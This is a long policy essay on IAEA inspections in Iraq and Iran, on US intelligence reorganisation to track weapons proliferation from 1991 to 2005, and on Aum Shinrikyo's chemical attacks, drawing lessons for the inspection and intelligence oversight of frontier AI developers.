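Inspectors began to arrive unannounced at sites in Iraq. Baute credits these visits with forcing Iraq to admit parts of the programme by the summer of 1991. From August 1994 the team had a permanent base in Baghdad, which worked far better than flying people in for short campaigns. The visits were never a complete surprise, though, because Iraqi cars followed the inspectors and radioed their direction, and helicopter crews had to file flight plans in advance.

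The team also took swipe samples. An inspector wipes a cloth over a wall or a machine, and a laboratory examines the microscopic particles it picks up. Uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. A few particles with a higher share can therefore reveal enrichment even after a thorough clean-up. Baute calls this one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification and counts it among the reasons the team uncovered Iraq's programme. Kelley thinks such samples added little in Iraq. Several gave false alarms because the IAEA had contaminated them itself, and inspectors wrongly accused Iraq as a result. The agency then introduced strict routines against contamination, so the method may have added little at first, as Kelley says, and later become as effective as Baute says. According to Kelley, testing Iraq's rivers was more useful,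 because the absence of telltale material showed that Iraq was not secretly producing plutonium.

The team used intelligence from member states to decide where to look. American, British and other officials briefed inspectors in Bahrain before they entered Iraq. The centrifuge specialists arrived with the serial numbers of machines they knew suppliers had delivered. In September 1991, a team acting on American intelligence raided two office buildings before dawn. Iraqi officials took back the papers from the first building. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over the papers they had found and spent several days in a stand-off in the car park. They left with two progress reports on the weapons programme, and these reports guided inspections for years.

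This help had drawbacks. About 90% of the people on those raids were American, and the United States had just led the war against Iraq. Kelley describes US management of the early inspections as heavy-handed and says it annoyed the Action Team. Baute writes that governments shared much more once the team had shown it could protect secrets and do good technical work, which took until after 1995.

Finally, the team studied what Iraq had bought. Foreign suppliers keep their own records, even when a government hides its buildings. The inspectors collected about 50,000 telexes, along with purchase orders and company brochures, to trace the routes equipment had taken to Iraq. Governments later used these findings to tighten export controls. However, purchases show only what a programme might be able to do. When the IAEA reviewed contracts for exports to Iraq in 2002, Baute found that even the details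 in them, combined with reports of smuggling attempts, were far from enough to tell what was happening inside the country.

Inspectors had uncovered the broad extent of the programme by August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised it, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it handed over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design before he did. It also let inspectors question everyone relevant, after usually limiting them to an official spokesperson on each technical subject.

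### From checking lists to judging whole states

Resolution 687 applied only to Iraq, a defeated country. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors some of the same powers in any state that accepts it. The state must describe much more of its nuclear work, including every building on a nuclear site and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take swipe samples. The Protocol would have covered the hidden buildings at Tuwaitha, but states can choose whether to join.

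The wider information also lets the agency's analysts work out how a particular state could get material for a bomb, instead of checking each facility's accounts separately. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. Analysts list the possible routes, such as taking fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimate how long each would take. Up to two years counts as near term, two to five as medium term, and more than five as long term. The agency carries out more inspections for shorter routes and those that use the most sensitive material. Analysts judge the secret steps by combining visits with satellite pictures, trade data and other information.

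When the agency has reviewed all this and found no sign of hidden work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This is a judgement and can be wrong. Kelley points out that Iraq received the broader conclusion in 2012 and then, in 2014, reported some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds at Mosul. These compounds were a long way from a bomb, but the agency had apparently not known about them.

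### Mistakes during the repair

Almost everyone expected the Iraq inspections to be short. Resolution 687 allowed 45 days for removing or destroying the forbidden items, but the work took until early 1994. Because the inspectors feared that the Security Council might end their mission at any moment, they destroyed centrifuge parts and blew up buildings before anyone had studied them properly. The destruction made Iraq less dangerous, but it also eliminated evidence of how far its engineers had got.

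The agency also lost knowledge through its own staff. So many people left the Action Team at the end of 1993 that only its leader provided continuity. The newcomers had to rebuild the lost knowledge, and they put it into databases that the next group could search. The IAEA did worse in South Africa, which had built and dismantled a small nuclear arsenal. Kelley reports that the agency lost the daily files from its 1993 inspections there and shredded those that turned up in 2008.

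The IAEA also stopped using "special inspections", which ordinary nuclear safeguards agreements let it demand when it needs more access than a routine visit provides. Kelley counts two minor uses, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has since forfeited the right in practice. Demanding one amounts to a public accusation and can cause a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers a "transparency visit", which the state can describe as voluntary. Such visits worked well in South Africa, which wanted the world to believe that its weapons were gone, but they are little use against a government that wants to hide something.

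Inspections in Iraq stopped in December 1998, around the time of an American bombing campaign, and did not resume for nearly four years. Sharp commercial satellite images became available a year after the inspections stopped, but a photograph of a roof reveals little about the work underneath. Defectors could exaggerate or invent stories, and nobody could go and check. Baute also blames the agency for publicising its findings poorly. By 1998 it had set out a coherent account of Iraq's programme in long technical reports to the Security Council, but many of the officials who had followed the work had changed jobs by 2002.

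### The findings of March 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the databases, a list of sites and machine tools compiled from about 1,500 earlier visits and interviews, and some of their former colleagues. Within three months they had dealt with most of the suspicions governments had raised. They also searched Iraqi trading companies and copied their records, which contradicted claims of a revived programme.

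On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites by then, according to a Newsweek passage printed with Baute's article. ElBaradei's finding contradicted the American intelligence estimate of 2002. He asked for more time to finish, but the invasion began that month. The US-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found nothing to contradict the IAEA.

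The inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war are the best evidence that intrusive inspection can work, because the inspectors publicly disagreed with a powerful member state and were right. But they worked under conditions that few inspectors will ever have. Iraq had been under sanctions for twelve years, the inspectors had unlimited legal access, and by 2003 the Iraqi government was cooperating in the hope of avoiding war.

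### The system in 2026

In June 2025, 191 states had IAEA safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had the Protocol in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) adds Guinea and Somalia, bringing the Protocol total to at least 146. For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. It had not finished evaluating another 63 that had both the Protocol and a comprehensive agreement covering all their nuclear material. In 2024, for 31 states with comprehensive agreements but no Protocol, it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use, much as it had done in Iraq before 1991.

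Iran is now the hardest case. It stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not seen its centrifuge workshops since. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and the agency withdrew its staff. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer verify how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether Iran is still enriching. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

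Iran still let inspectors into undamaged sites for a while, according to the IAEA (2026), but that ended with new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) confirms that it visited no other site in the latest quarter. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

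Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. It also worries that information about its programme will leak, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, replies that no technical or safety reason prevents a visit and that Iran has no right to suspend its obligations. The four governments have the stronger legal case, but a state that expects others to bomb its declared sites has a strong motive to declare less. The IAEA's board has passed resolutions since June 2025, but inspectors have not returned to the damaged plants.

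### An IAEA for AI

The wider declaration would be the easiest part of this system to copy. Developers could report their data centres, large training runs and unreleased models, and how their staff use those models. Inspectors could compare the reports with chip sales, electricity use and cloud companies' records. This might expose a developer that had split one large run among several cloud providers, because the inspectors would see all the pieces together. METR's review of Anthropic was closer to a transparency visit, because the company had invited the reviewers and could redact what they published.

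AI inspectors could have two counterparts to the swipe sample. A data centre could save short, random records of what its chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun a few to check whether they matched the declared job. Inspectors could also question a finished model for signs of undeclared distillation, since a model trained on another's outputs may pick up some of its quirks. But a model can also pick up those quirks by accident, because the internet contains a lot of AI-written text. Inspectors would need to rule that out before accusing anyone, just as the IAEA had to learn to avoid contaminating its own samples.

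The declaration and the chip records would cover only work that needs a scarce physical input and leaves visible traces. Inspectors could count advanced chips much as they count uranium, but they would not know which building to inspect if someone were modifying a downloaded model at home. AI inspectors would also have less time. The IAEA considers a two-year route to bomb material short, while open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones at hacking within months.

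The comparison fails most clearly when someone tries to take a capability back. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing even though a second party now has the whole model. Iran's 441 kg of uranium is a finite amount even while nobody can find it, and inspectors could one day weigh it and ship it out of the country. If they found and deleted one copy of a model, they still wouldn't know how many others existed.

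Iraq submitted to inspection because it had lost a war, and South Africa cooperated because it wanted to be trusted. Governments could require frontier developers to accept inspection as a condition of doing business, but they couldn't require it of anonymous users of downloaded models. Inspectors would therefore have to do most of their work before a developer publishes the weights. If they had first heard of GLM-5.3 when Z.ai announced it, they would have had two weeks to do that work.

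## How US intelligence reorganised to track weapons proliferation, 1991 to 2005

The inspectors who searched Iraq after the 1991 war relied on American intelligence to know where to look, but the American agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because their analysts had seen no formal, coordinated programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, describes the analysts' surprise when they learned after the war how many ways of enriching uranium Iraq had been pursuing. Over the next 14 years the US government repeatedly reorganised how it tracked weapons programmes. Late in that period the agencies made the opposite mistake and reported an Iraqi programme that did not exist.

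### A system built around the Soviet Union

US intelligence devoted 58% of its resources to the Soviet Union in 1980, and the share had fallen to 50% by 1990. Robert Gates gave these figures to the Senate and House intelligence committees in April 1992. As director of central intelligence, he ran the CIA and loosely oversaw the other agencies, and he was about to cut the share to 34% for the states that replaced the Soviet Union. He offered the numbers as proof that the agencies had never watched only one country. That is fair, but all other countries and subjects together had received half the resources or less in 1980 and 1990.

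The agencies' methods suited a single large rival. Soviet missiles sat in fixed silos and flew from known test ranges, so satellites could count them every year. An analyst could spend a career on one weapon and use new photographs to correct earlier mistakes.

James Woolsey, who succeeded Gates, told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee in February 1993 that more than 25 countries might have or be developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He said they bought parts through front companies, and that whenever a government stopped one supplier, others appeared. Much of the equipment was "dual-use", meaning it also had ordinary civilian or military uses. A satellite photograph of a chemical plant may not show whether the plant makes pesticide or nerve agent.

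Woolsey therefore wanted more human sources, who could explain what scattered technical clues meant. He also wanted to judge intelligence by whether it helped stop a shipment rather than by how many reports it produced. *The Continuing Threat From Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oehler 1996) quoted John Deutch, then the CIA's director, as saying that the new disorder made people yearn for the 1960s and 1970s, when they had known what they were facing. One reason was that individual groups, as well as governments, had become willing to trade in weapons technology.

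### The Nonproliferation Center

The CIA's main response was the Nonproliferation Center, which Gordon Oehler ran. Spring 1992 is the better date for its founding. Woolsey, who was in charge of the centre, told the senators in February 1993, less than a year after the event, that Gates had established it "last spring", and a biographical note on Oehler dates his appointment as its director to May 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Push to End Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Changes U.S. Spy Game* instead credits an earlier CIA director, William Webster, with founding it in 1989.

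The centre could request a lot from other agencies but had little power to give them orders. In April 1993 a directive from the Director of Central Intelligence (1993) created a committee under the centre's chief, with senior members from 18 agencies and offices, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Customs Service. Members could share information, identify research needs and recommend plans, but under the directive the committee could not give them orders or money.

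In 1996 *IC21*, a study by House Intelligence Committee staff of how intelligence should change, found that no directive set out the centre's own authority and that other offices did the analysis of weapons programmes. The centre sat inside the CIA's analytical branch and had to compete with it for staff and money. Congress had been adding to the centre's powers since 1993, while CIA managers reduced its authority, personnel and budget.

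All seven intelligence centres that existed then had trouble recruiting. Their staff were all on loan from other offices, and many feared they would be passed over for promotion at their home offices. In 1993 the analytical branch's managers reviewed the staff they had lent out and found that 40% ranked among their weakest performers, with an even higher proportion among those in the centres.

Coordination still brought some improvements. When the Nonproliferation Center took charge of requests for satellite pictures of weapons sites, it reviewed the whole worldwide list. The agencies then met more than three times as many of their needs for such pictures. The centre also produced a report on what all the agencies were spending on proliferation, which the House committee found useful. Some officials interviewed by the staff thought that any new centre needed at least five years to become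 effective, and the CIA replaced this one after nine years.

### The Pentagon's two changes

In December 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, launched the Counterproliferation Initiative. Unlike nonproliferation, which tries to stop weapons from spreading, counterproliferation also prepares for when they spread anyway. Aspin drew the lesson from Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the United States had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and then failed to destroy its chemical and biological programmes during the Gulf War. The armed forces now had to plan for enemies who already had such weapons, which meant buying detectors, protective equipment and better means of attacking buried sites.

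The Pentagon could order its own forces to prepare and could pay for the equipment from its own budget, so the initiative had a more direct effect than anything the Nonproliferation Center could do. But it had no authority over other departments, and progress was slow. Spaulding (1999), in *The Deutch Commission Report*, wrote that the government could still detect only a handful of the thousands of possible chemical and biological threats. New equipment took an average of ten years to get from research to the field.

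In 1998 the Pentagon merged several of its agencies into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The new agency worked on counterproliferation, carried out arms control inspections, and helped former Soviet states secure or destroy their weapons. It had its own staff and programme money to do this work, but it used intelligence from other agencies and could not tell the CIA or the NSA what to collect.

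### India's tests and the Deutch Commission

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and US intelligence agencies gave no warning. The party that had just won India's election had openly promised to make the country a nuclear power. George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong.

Jeremiah reported in June that both analysts and policymakers had expected India's new leaders to reason as Americans would. They assumed the government would not risk sanctions by testing, and treated its promise as campaign talk. The agencies also had too few human sources in India and too few people to examine satellite images, and the Indians had hidden their preparations well. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge analysts' assumptions, especially when a new government took power.

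In 1995, American satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test, and American diplomats used the evidence to persuade India to call it off. This was the kind of usable intelligence that Woolsey had wanted. But Indian officials also learned what the satellites could see, and they did much of the preparation for the 1998 tests at night.

The agencies were also stretched. They concentrated on about ten states, although they had identified well over 50 as possible buyers, suppliers or transit points, according to *Unclassified Statement for the Record* (Lauder, 1999). Lauder, the CIA director's special assistant for nonproliferation, warned of "a continued and growing risk of surprise".

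Lauder was speaking to a commission that Congress had created to examine how the whole government dealt with proliferation. Deutch, who had left the CIA, led it with Senator Arlen Specter. The Deutch Commission's *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) concluded that the government was "not effectively organized to combat proliferation" and had no system for tracking what it spent on the problem.

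The missing budget figures had practical effects. Spaulding, the commission's executive director, explains that each department chose its own programmes and separate congressional committees approved them. At least ten committees shared the work in the House alone. Several departments could therefore pay for similar detectors while other needs went unmet. Money was also hard to move quickly. In 1998, officials struggled to find the funds for an operation to remove five kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Georgia.

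The commission wanted a national director in the White House to lead a council of senior officials and draw up one plan for all the departments. It also asked for a single budget category for proliferation. Congress had barred it from assessing how well the country could respond to an attack at home, but the commissioners thought domestic response belonged in the same plan. They pointed to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway as a sign of what a small group could do.

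The commission's main complaint was still true nine years later. *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of another commission, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, found that no single person was in charge of preventing proliferation. The deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism told the Graham-Talent commission that terrorism with weapons of mass destruction took up only about 15% of the job.

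Better organisation would have solved only part of the problem. In *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, Sokolski (2018), a former member of the Deutch Commission, reports on a two-year review of eight cases by more than 50 officials and scholars. The review found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason governments failed to act. American officials understood Pakistan's progress towards a bomb well but cared more about other goals. When they did want to act, as with South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, they acted at the first signs and succeeded.

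### WINPAC and the 2002 estimate

In 2001 the CIA combined the Nonproliferation Center with its arms control and weapons analysts to form the Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation and Arms Control Center, or WINPAC. The CIA describes a staff of engineers, scientists, mathematicians and foreign affairs specialists. OODA Loop's *CIA Is Stepping Up Attempts To Monitor Spread of Weapons* mentions a new 500-person unit under Tenet, which is almost certainly WINPAC. WINPAC could assign its own analysts to a problem, which the Nonproliferation Center mostly could not do. But the CIA's clandestine service still ran the spies, and WINPAC could not direct the weapons experts in other agencies.

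In March 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples after officials overseas seized a shipment. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for uranium centrifuges. The attempted purchase became the main evidence for the nuclear part of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by all the agencies. In it, the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

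After the invasion, American searchers found none of this. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb to find out why. The WMD Commission (2005) told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. UN nuclear inspectors had judged the nuclear programme correctly before the war.

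The commission's *Case Study* shows how the agencies misjudged the tubes. Everyone agreed that Iraq could use them in centrifuges, and most agencies concluded from this that it intended to. Experts at the Department of Energy, which knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use and were more likely meant for small rockets. Rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 used tubes of exactly the same size and material. But the Army's experts on conventional weapons wrongly judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA dismissed this as a probable cover story.

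The final judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme had weaker support than the near-agreement among agencies suggested. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy, which had the best-qualified experts, rejected the most important evidence, the aluminium tubes, but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines.

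The CIA had argued that rockets would not need such precise tubes. Post-war investigators found that the tubes were in fact for rockets. Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications partly to improve accuracy and partly because they feared being blamed for failures, a motive that analysts in Washington could hardly have guessed.

The biological case rested on even weaker evidence. Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile weapons laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department's collectors did not check his story properly, and CIA analysts trusted it because it fitted what they already thought. Serious doubts about him arose before the war, but nobody passed them to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was preparing to present the case against Iraq to the UN. In the president's daily briefings, repeated articles based on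 the same source looked like separate confirmation.

The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions. Time's *No Holds Barred* points out that it did not settle whether senior officials then exaggerated what the analysts told them. The commission also found some successes, including the discovery of Libya's nuclear programme.

### Missing a programme and inventing one

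In 1990 analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had no advanced programme. By 2002 they were afraid of repeating that mistake. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares the joint estimates, later observed that they had worried about another surprise like the one in 1991.

Suppose that five of 50 suspect countries have secret weapons programmes. Analysts who demand strong evidence identify three of the five and wrongly accuse two other countries. After being criticised for missing two programmes, they accept weaker evidence. They then identify all five but wrongly accuse 14 countries, so most of their accusations are false. Unless the evidence improves, analysts can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

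The analysts working on Iraq also misread what evidence they had. A standard rule of probability shows how much a new fact should change a belief:

odds after the fact = odds before it × (chance of the fact if there is a programme ÷ chance of the fact if there is none)

A country that made this type of rocket was at least as likely to buy the tubes as one that was building centrifuges, so the purchase should not have made a nuclear programme seem more likely.

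The rule also applies when a search finds nothing. If finding a secret workshop would make a programme more likely, then finding none must make it at least slightly less likely. Iraq was good at hiding things, so an empty building was only weak evidence against a programme. Some analysts nevertheless took missing or contradictory evidence as proof that Iraq was still hiding its weapons. The WMD Commission concluded that they had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

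Analysts had been more careful in 1997, when they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb and admitted that they did not know whether it had started. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq in 2002, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of the decisions to stop. But it blamed the agencies for failing to tell policymakers how little they knew. In 1992, Gates had announced a new senior post on the National Intelligence Council to guard against this. Its holder was to make sure that estimates included dissents and separated facts from guesses. The 2002 estimate did record dissents, but its readers could still conclude that the evidence was strong.

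The WMD Commission's *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* notes that US intelligence agencies reported an Iraqi biological weapons programme with "high confidence" while missing how ambitious al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan was. Treating every potential threat with more suspicion would have made the overestimate of Iraq worse. Analysts needed better information about al-Qaeda, and much of it was available from public or government sources that they did not monitor well.

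### The National Counterproliferation Center

A law passed in December 2004 created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies, and called for a new centre to coordinate their work on proliferation. The National Counterproliferation Center was founded on 21 November 2005, according to its *History of NCPC*. Its charter made it the main body for managing and coordinating intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, from planning and collection to the interception of shipments.

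The new centre had a broader mandate than the Nonproliferation Center, but it still depended on other agencies' spies and satellites. Its influence came from the director of national intelligence, whose powers were limited. In its letter to Bush, the WMD Commission called those powers "only relatively broader than before" and predicted that the CIA and the Defense Department would try to get around the new director.

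In 2010 the CIA opened its own counterproliferation centre. ExecutiveGov reports that it combined the clandestine service's proliferation division with part of WINPAC, so that analysts would work beside the officers who ran spies. Unlike the national centre, the CIA's centre could carry out operations. Government Executive's *CIA opens counterproliferation center* (2010) describes growing criticism that the intelligence agencies duplicated one another's work. The national centre was still useful. In 2018 Sokolski suggested expanding the methods of its Strategic Interdiction Group, which worked to disrupt the weapons trade.

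Congress added biosecurity to the national centre's name and duties in 2022. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40% and that other parts of the office would absorb the centre's work. Under that plan, the United States would have no separate national centre for proliferation by 2026.

### Who can collect information about AI

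The bodies that now study dangerous AI capabilities differ mainly in whether they can get information that developers want to withhold.

| Body | How it gets information | Does it need the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements, and tests of public models | Yes, for unreleased models and internal records |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary access, and tests of public models | Yes, for unreleased models and internal records |
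| METR | Invitations from developers, and tests of public models | Yes, for unreleased models and internal records |
| European Commission's AI Office | Legal power to demand documents and model access | No, if the developer offers general-purpose models in the EU |
| CIA and NSA | Secret collection abroad | No, but the law restricts spying on Americans |
| FBI | Investigations, with court orders where the law requires them | No, but it needs legal grounds |

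Like the Nonproliferation Center, CAISI has expertise but can't compel anyone to cooperate. The intelligence agencies can investigate people who have announced nothing, but they may need CAISI's specialists to judge what they find. The government had a similar split in 2002, when the CIA had the tubes and the Department of Energy had the centrifuge experts. If CAISI and the intelligence agencies disagree about a foreign AI project, policymakers will need to know which of them has the relevant technical knowledge.

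AI testers have an advantage over the analysts of 2002, who had reports of Iraqi weapons but no weapons to test. Once a developer has published a model's weights, several teams can run the model and check one another's results. But these tests measure what a model can do, and don't show who is using it or why. Lauder called intentions the hardest thing for intelligence to discover, and they will be at least as hard to discover when thousands of people download the same model.

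*Does the capability need a scarce physical input?* Purchases of advanced chips are a useful but ambiguous clue, because the same chips can train a model to write advertisements or to attack computer networks. An analyst who infers a buyer's purpose from what the chips could do would repeat the mistake made over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

A small group that modifies a downloaded model is hard to spot from outside, as al-Qaeda's biological work was. The WMD Commission recommended using regulation to create new sources of information on biological weapons, because spies and satellites worked badly against them. The AI equivalent might be to require cloud companies to know their customers and report suspicious work, though this would miss anyone who used their own computer.

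Intelligence helped governments stop shipments of machine tools and chemicals at ports. AI model weights can't be taken back once they spread, so a warning is most useful while only one holder has them and can still be persuaded or protected. After that, a warning can only help defenders prepare.

*Can its holders be obliged or induced to cooperate?* Secret collection doesn't require cooperation, so it can reach some people whom inspectors and voluntary testers can't. But collection alone doesn't stop them, and the Pakistani case showed that officials may know a great deal about a programme and still give something else priority.

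## Aum Shinrikyo, a small group that intelligence agencies missed

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring about 5,500. US intelligence had been reorganising since the Gulf War to find secret weapons programmes, but it looked mainly at states, and Aum was a private group with offices it ran legally in New York and Moscow. Seven months after the attack, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) quoted a senior American law enforcement official as saying of Aum, "They weren't on our radar screen".

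### Money, scientists and legal protection

Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987 and preached that only his followers would be saved in a coming world war. The group was small compared with a state, but by 1995 it had perhaps 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia.

In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation. A 1947 law, passed in reaction to the imperial government's treatment of religious groups, barred officials from investigating the religious activities or doctrine of these corporations. Police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials and experts told the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this was nearly impossible in practice. Within six years Aum's assets grew from about $4.3 million to more than $1 billion. Much of the money came from followers, who had to hand over their possessions.

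Aum also recruited graduates of leading universities. The group copied the structure of a government. Its science ministry reportedly had over 300 members and was led by a physicist who had worked in a steel company's research department. Masami Tsuchiya, the head of its chemical team, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university.

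### The warning signs and who held them

| Date | Warning sign | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Families reported kidnappings and assaults, and a lawyer for Aum's opponents vanished with his wife and baby son | Japanese police | Members confessed to the three murders only after the subway attack |
| June 1993 | About 100 people complained of fumes from a building in Tokyo | Local residents | Members said in 1995 that they had been releasing anthrax |
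| August 1993 | Aum tried to buy precision laser equipment | An American manufacturer and export officials | The sale fell through |
| September 1993 | Aum's leaders flew to Australia with dangerous chemicals, some in containers marked as soap | Australian customs and police | A court fined two members about $1,750 each, and Australia later refused them visas |
| June 1994 | Sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto | Japanese police | Suspicion first fell on a local resident |
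| July 1994 | A strange smell spread from the area of Aum's main compound | Japanese police | Aum refused them entry and they did not pursue it |
| Late 1994 | Members broke into technology companies to steal research | Japanese police | Police arrested some of the burglars |
| 15 March 1995 | Three cases with devices for spraying turned up in a subway station | Authorities in Tokyo | The cases held no liquid that anyone could test |

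Some outsiders came close to the truth. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, a non-government expert, concluded that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. He did not name Aum, but other commentators had noticed its interest in sarin.

The Japanese police held most of the clues, but they deferred to Aum's religious status. Experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum regularly seized former members in the street without police interference, and that the lack of interference made the group bolder. Followers in the armed forces warned Aum of a planned police raid, and its leaders decided to attack the subway to disrupt the investigation.

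Foreign governments mostly encountered Aum through its purchases. In Australia, Aum used two front companies to acquire a remote sheep station. After customs officers seized its chemicals, it got its estate agent and its geologist, both Australians, to buy replacements from local wholesalers for cash. Police found traces of sarin near dead sheep on the property only after the Tokyo attack. Aum's New York office sold fewer than 100 books a year while trying to buy lasers and scientific software.

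American export controls also focused on countries. They restricted sales of one type of molecular design software to China but not to Japan, so they did not stop a private group in Japan from ordering it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that sellers were sometimes a better safeguard than the rules. The laser equipment manufacturer became suspicious and called the export authorities, but a software company shipped its product after one telephone call and a sales order.

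These clues look more obvious together than they did separately. Japan had about 200,000 recognised religious groups, nearly all harmless, and the police would have raised many false alarms if they had treated every bad smell or odd purchase as a sign of chemical weapons. But kidnapping and murder were reason enough to search Aum's buildings, even without suspicion of a weapon, and a search for a missing person would probably have found the laboratories.

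### Why the biological work failed and the chemical work partly succeeded

In 1995 Japanese authorities believed Aum had produced one biological toxin and feared it had also produced anthrax. Its biologist, Seiichi Endo, told police he had been close to finishing a weapon. Investigators have not linked any illness to the group's biological releases. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later led a study of the group for the Center for a New American Security, and his team interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders (CNAS, 2011).

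Danzig attributed much of the difference to skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", he said at the study's launch, according to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist could follow a recipe using familiar materials. Tsuchiya worked close to his own field, but Endo had studied viruses, and Aum worked mostly with bacteria.

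Even the chemists fell far short of their plans. Prosecutors said Asahara wanted 70 tonnes of sarin within 40 days of the factory's completion. The factory made about 30 kilograms before an accident shut it down. Aum also spread its effort across assault rifles, laser weapons, uranium and a supposed earthquake machine. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that four members who helped build the factory said they had not known what it was for. If that was true, secrecy had also stopped them from noticing mistakes that affected sarin production.

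Fear of discovery also weakened Aum's ability to attack. After police came to its gate in July 1994 but went no further, Aum apparently destroyed the equipment it had used in Matsumoto, so it had no tested way of releasing sarin the following year. It made the sarin for the subway attack in a small laboratory the day before. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if the sarin and the means of releasing it had been better. That estimate assumes everything else would have gone well, which was rare for Aum. Still, the police visit probably saved lives, although the later threat of a raid prompted the attack.

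### Two readings of the case for AI

One explanation for Aum's failure is that it lacked what biologists call "tacit knowledge", know-how that is hard to write down. AI may lower this barrier because a model, unlike a manual, can answer questions and look at photographs to help explain why an experiment went wrong. Another explanation is that Aum had enough information, but that hands-on experience and good organisation matter more. The Senate staff found plenty of instructions for chemical weapons in a brief internet search in 1995.

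In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide practical skill, which both readings treat as one thing, by how long it takes to learn. A beginner can learn to handle basic instruments in weeks and to follow a procedure in weeks or months, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They therefore argue that inexperience with basic laboratory work is weak protection. Aum's record fits this division fairly well, since the group could buy equipment and recruit graduates but had trouble when things went wrong.

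AI models already do well on written questions about such failures. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author's account of a laboratory trial, published by METR (2026). The trial tested whether that ability helps a beginner do laboratory work.

### Trials of AI help for novices

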